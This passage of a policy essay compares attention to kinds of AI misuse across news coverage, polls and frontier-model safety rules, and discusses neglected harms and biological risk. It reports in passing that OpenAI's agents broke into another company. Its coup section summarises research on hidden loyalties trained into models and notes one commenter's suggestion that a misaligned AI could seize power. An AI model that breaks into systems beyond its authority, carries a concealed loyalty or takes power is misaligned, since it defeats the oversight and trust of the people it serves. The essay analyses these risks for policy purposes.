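Future panels could ask about biological weapons and hacking separately, set separate thresholds for deaths and financial losses, and ask how much harm AI adds. They could also include questions that will be resolved within a year or two, such as how many novices will complete a repeat of the Active Site trial or how much AI-related fraud the FBI will record. Poor forecasts on those questions would give reason to distrust the same people's estimates of a pandemic. Accurate forecasts would support those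 estimates only modestly, since someone can predict fraud losses well without knowing how many people want to start an epidemic.

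## Which kinds of misuse get attention and which do not

People neglect a kind of misuse when they give it little attention relative to the harm it is likely to do. Few people worry about chatbots helping terrorists build nuclear weapons, for example, but that may be reasonable, because scarce materials are a bigger obstacle than missing knowledge.

A claim that a risk is neglected is only as reliable as the estimate of its harm. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about AI-assisted biological weapons and 100 about AI-assisted fraud. If biological weapons have ten times the expected harm of fraud, they are the neglected topic, but if they have only a tenth, fraud is the neglected topic. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is far wider than the gap between these two cases, so counting articles can't show which topic is neglected. Claims of neglect are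 safer when the harm is well documented, or when some group that could help gives the problem almost no attention.

Attention also needs to be measured separately for journalists, the public, lawmakers, AI companies and researchers, because they focus on different things and one group's attention doesn't always make up for another's neglect. For example, a new criminal law against sexual deepfakes does not make an AI company test its image model before release.

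### News coverage

The most useful study of news coverage is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It draws on 12,385 English-language articles that described harms from AI, from six countries and published between January 2022 and October 2024. An LLM sorted the harms into seven categories, including misuse.

Journalists gave misuse as a whole substantial coverage. It appeared in 31% of these articles in the United States, 39% in Australia, and between 31% and 39% in the other four countries. It was the most common category in Britain, Australia, India and Israel. In the United States and South Africa it came second to social, economic and environmental harms such as job losses.

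The misuse category is too broad to show which kinds of misuse they were neglecting, because it combines disinformation, cyberattacks, weapons and scams. The examples suggest that much of the American coverage was about politics. Right-leaning outlets had the highest share of misuse articles (43%), but these included complaints that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda". Left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories, and very few of their articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons.

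The sample also excludes paywalled articles, and it ends before most of the events that now shape the debate, including the Grok scandal and the hacking results of 2026. Other studies use categories that are even harder to compare. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found "societal risks", a very broad category, in about half of the articles it examined worldwide.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) provides more recent figures, based on 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles. The share that mentioned both AI and a word for risk or uncertainty rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. This method overcounts articles about AI risk, since an article can mention AI in one paragraph and an uncertain economy in another.

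Shen's study doesn't give a usable share of coverage for each kind of misuse. It splits every article among several topics and adds up the weights to follow changes over time. Phishing and deepfake impersonation mostly appear under privacy and security, so the misuse series leaves out much of the fraud coverage. The causes Shen found for selected peaks in the misuse series included autonomous weapons, surveillance, political content and drone warfare in Ukraine, but not biological weapons.

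### What the public worries about

Americans seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The poll came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, which might have been expected to increase concern about autonomous agents.

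In a larger survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov ask 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms of AI in late 2025. Job loss worried 64%, losing the ability to think for oneself 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ranked above AI "going rogue", which came last at 27%, so each of these three kinds of misuse worried between a quarter and a half of Americans.

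The level of concern depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reported in 2025 that 85% were concerned about such attacks, but this included people who were only "somewhat" concerned. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 27% worried about rogue AI in Anthropic's survey. How harms rank within one survey is more informative than how percentages compare across surveys.

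Only a few surveys name specific kinds of misuse. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking study that asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns. The top three were misinformation (including deepfakes), scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. These scored clearly higher than the bottom 12 concerns, but their lead over job losses, in fourth place, was less certain. The participants had just read a description of each concern with vivid examples, such as a scammer cloning a child's voice, so the study measures how worrying people find these ideas once someone explains them. It is still good evidence that the public doesn't dismiss fraud or repression.

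It is harder to tell how much attention sexual imagery gets. Clearer Thinking's description of deepfakes was mostly about propaganda, so we can learn little about fake nudes from the high score. Terrorism in Anthropic's survey is just as ambiguous, because respondents could have been thinking of a virus or a truck bomb.

People in positions of influence have different priorities. In IST's 2026 survey *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, and automated disinformation came next. Reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked AI leaders in private what worried them most, and almost all named an engineered pathogen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about AI-assisted biological weapons. So the people who build the models worry most about a danger that newspapers seldom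 cover and pollsters seldom ask about by name.

### What laws and company policies cover

The rules for frontier models are much closer to the executives' concerns than to the public's. The table compares two sets of government rules with three company policies as they stood at the end of 2025. The government rules are the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53, a California law on frontier models.

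| Kind of misuse | EU code | SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber operations | Yes | Only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Monitored, but no formal threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes, on a large scale or of important decision-makers | No | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
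| Fraud | Not by name | Only huge thefts by an AI acting without oversight | No | No | No |
| Sexual imagery | Not by name | No | No | No | No |
| Surveillance and repression | Not by name | No | No | No | No |

All five also cover dangers from the AI itself, such as escaping human control or speeding up AI research. Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, listed unconventional weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour as the areas developers agreed on. The companies revise their policies often, but all three were still assessing biological weapons risk in 2026.

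According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires developers to always assess four named risks (weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and to look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer could count sexual imagery among these other risks, but it has more discretion to leave it out than it does with the four named risks. The code is voluntary, and its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

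SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary fraud can't qualify, however large the total losses, because they come from many separate incidents. Even the $6.3 billion Binance theft would probably not count, because human hackers directed it.

OpenAI's policy has a similar effect. Until April 2025, the company tracked persuasion alongside hacking and weapons. It then limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would continue to forbid political manipulation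 and investigate influence operations.

Researchers have now measured AI's persuasiveness on tens of thousands of people, so measurement can't be the main objection. Severity is the harder condition to meet, because a manipulated election may kill nobody and the damage has no agreed monetary value. Google had much the same evidence available when it added harmful manipulation to its own policy five months later. The two companies seem to disagree mainly about whether manipulation belongs with the catastrophic harms.

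The decision affects when safeguards apply. If a model crosses a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. A rule against political manipulation mostly works after release, when investigators find and ban accounts. OpenAI does still report on influence operations, and its reports are among the most detailed available.

### Candidates for neglect

Fraud gets plenty of attention from the public, the police and banks. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 each, which gives banks a financial reason to prevent these scams. AI safety policies leave fraud out, but this may not matter much. Another test showing that chatbots can write convincing emails would add little, and banks and phone companies are better placed to block the payments or calls. The larger gap is in research, since no published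 trial measures how much more money criminals steal with AI.

Lawmakers have acted unusually quickly on sexual imagery. The Take It Down Act, a US law of May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms now have to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Child protection charities and, since the Grok scandal, regulators also follow the problem closely. AI developers have neglected it. Their frontier policies have no threshold for it, although the harm is well documented and AI's role in causing it is clearer than for any other kind of misuse. Developers can also prevent much of it by blocking their models from editing photographs of real people, as xAI's belated restrictions on Grok suggest.

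Surveillance and repression are more clearly neglected. The public worries about them, and Anthropic has published cases such as the phone-tracking system in Mali, but the usual remedies fail when the offender is a government. Victims can't complain to the police if the police are tracking them. The EU's AI Act restricts some uses of facial recognition but exempts military and national security work, where much of the danger lies. Bengio and colleagues did not assess surveillance separately as a kind of malicious use. Without that assessment or a count of victims, officials have little evidence to act on and little reason to collect it.

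Attacks with guns and ordinary explosives get a lot of news coverage when the attacker has used a chatbot, and prosecutors have taken an interest too. They get much less attention from safety researchers and in frontier AI policies. Chin notes that some people add explosives to the standard list of unconventional weapons, but most policies don't. One reason is that a bombing kills far fewer people than a pandemic could. Another is that bomb-making instructions were online long before chatbots, so AI may add little. Nobody has measured how much it adds, although comparing chatbots with search engines would be far easier than running a laboratory trial in virology.

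Every set of rules in the table includes chemical weapons, but in practice they get lower priority than biological weapons, and companies publish much less about them. The lower priority is defensible because chemical agents don't spread from person to person. But listing chemical weapons in a policy can make them look better studied than they are.

### Using AI to seize power

The least familiar of these risks is a coup carried out with the help of AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out the argument. Anyone who wants to seize a country now needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the government running, and their refusal can stop a coup. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and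 officials, a small group might be able to seize power without their cooperation.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later relies on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Its suggested protections include testing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

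The possibility has received some attention. The concentration of power came fifth of 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, and experts in the Delphi survey scored its severity almost as high as that of weapons and cyberattacks. But none of the rules in the table lists it as a kind of misuse. Those rules mostly concern what outsiders might do with a model, while the most likely plotters here are insiders, such as executives and heads of government, who would also have to write or enforce any rule against it.

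The argument is speculative. It assumes AI much more capable and more deeply involved in armed forces than today's, and opponents of a coup might have good AI as well. Its supporters also disagree about how it relates to other dangers. One commenter on the post argued that plotters would have to trust their AI so much that a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. If so, work on preventing coups may overlap with work on preventing loss of control of AI, which makes the low level of attention to coups harder to justify.

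### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics often blame the neglect of some kinds of misuse on fear of an AI apocalypse. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* argued that people should stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News (*What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026) that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood deserves.

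Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various risks.

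The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment they raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. All groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

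One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the earlier one may have been due to chance.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because participants answered soon after reading. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, but a parliament has limited time to debate, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both pandemics and deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the study leaves open what happens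 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

The rules for frontier models cover catastrophes and leave out most everyday harms, which is consistent with that worry but doesn't show that work on catastrophes displaced work on everyday harms. The Take It Down Act became law in the same year as SB 53, and different legislators and campaigners worked on each. Without the fear of catastrophe, California might have passed a law on fraud, or it might not have passed a law at all.

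*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar weakness in the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by creating hype and investment. ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and it could also have caused the talk. Talk of extinction may not be very effective at winning attention either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health.

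None of these studies compared biological weapons with fraud or sexual imagery. Headlines about a biological attack might affect readers differently from headlines about extinction, because such an attack is misuse by people and could fall well short of extinction.

### Whether biology deserves extra attention

The main argument for giving biology more attention than its record of harm justifies is that the first failure could be irreversible. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the general principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

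Ordinary institutions also provide less protection against biological attacks than against cyberattacks and fraud. Police usually investigate after a crime, and arresting the attacker would not stop a contagious virus. People can't protect themselves with the precautions they take against hacking, such as being careful with passwords. No company loses money to biological attacks every day, as banks do to fraud, so companies have less incentive to prevent them. Preparation therefore probably depends on governments and AI developers.

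The argument against giving biology extra attention is that it already receives it, at least from the people who write frontier safety policies. The value of more work depends on how much others have already done as well as on the size of the danger. The first good study of AI-assisted repression might add much more than another written virology test would. The strict filters that come with extra caution also block research that could help prevent disease. The principle in *Big bang, low bar* is hard to apply when nobody knows the probability of a disaster, because almost any imagined one can pass a low enough bar.

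The risk of biological weapons is serious enough to justify more spending than past attacks would suggest, but not every kind of biological safeguard necessarily needs more attention. Companies have repeatedly tested chatbots, but biological design tools seldom get such tests, and there are still no laboratory trials with trained biologists. More work on those two gaps would probably be more useful than giving chatbots another round of exam questions.
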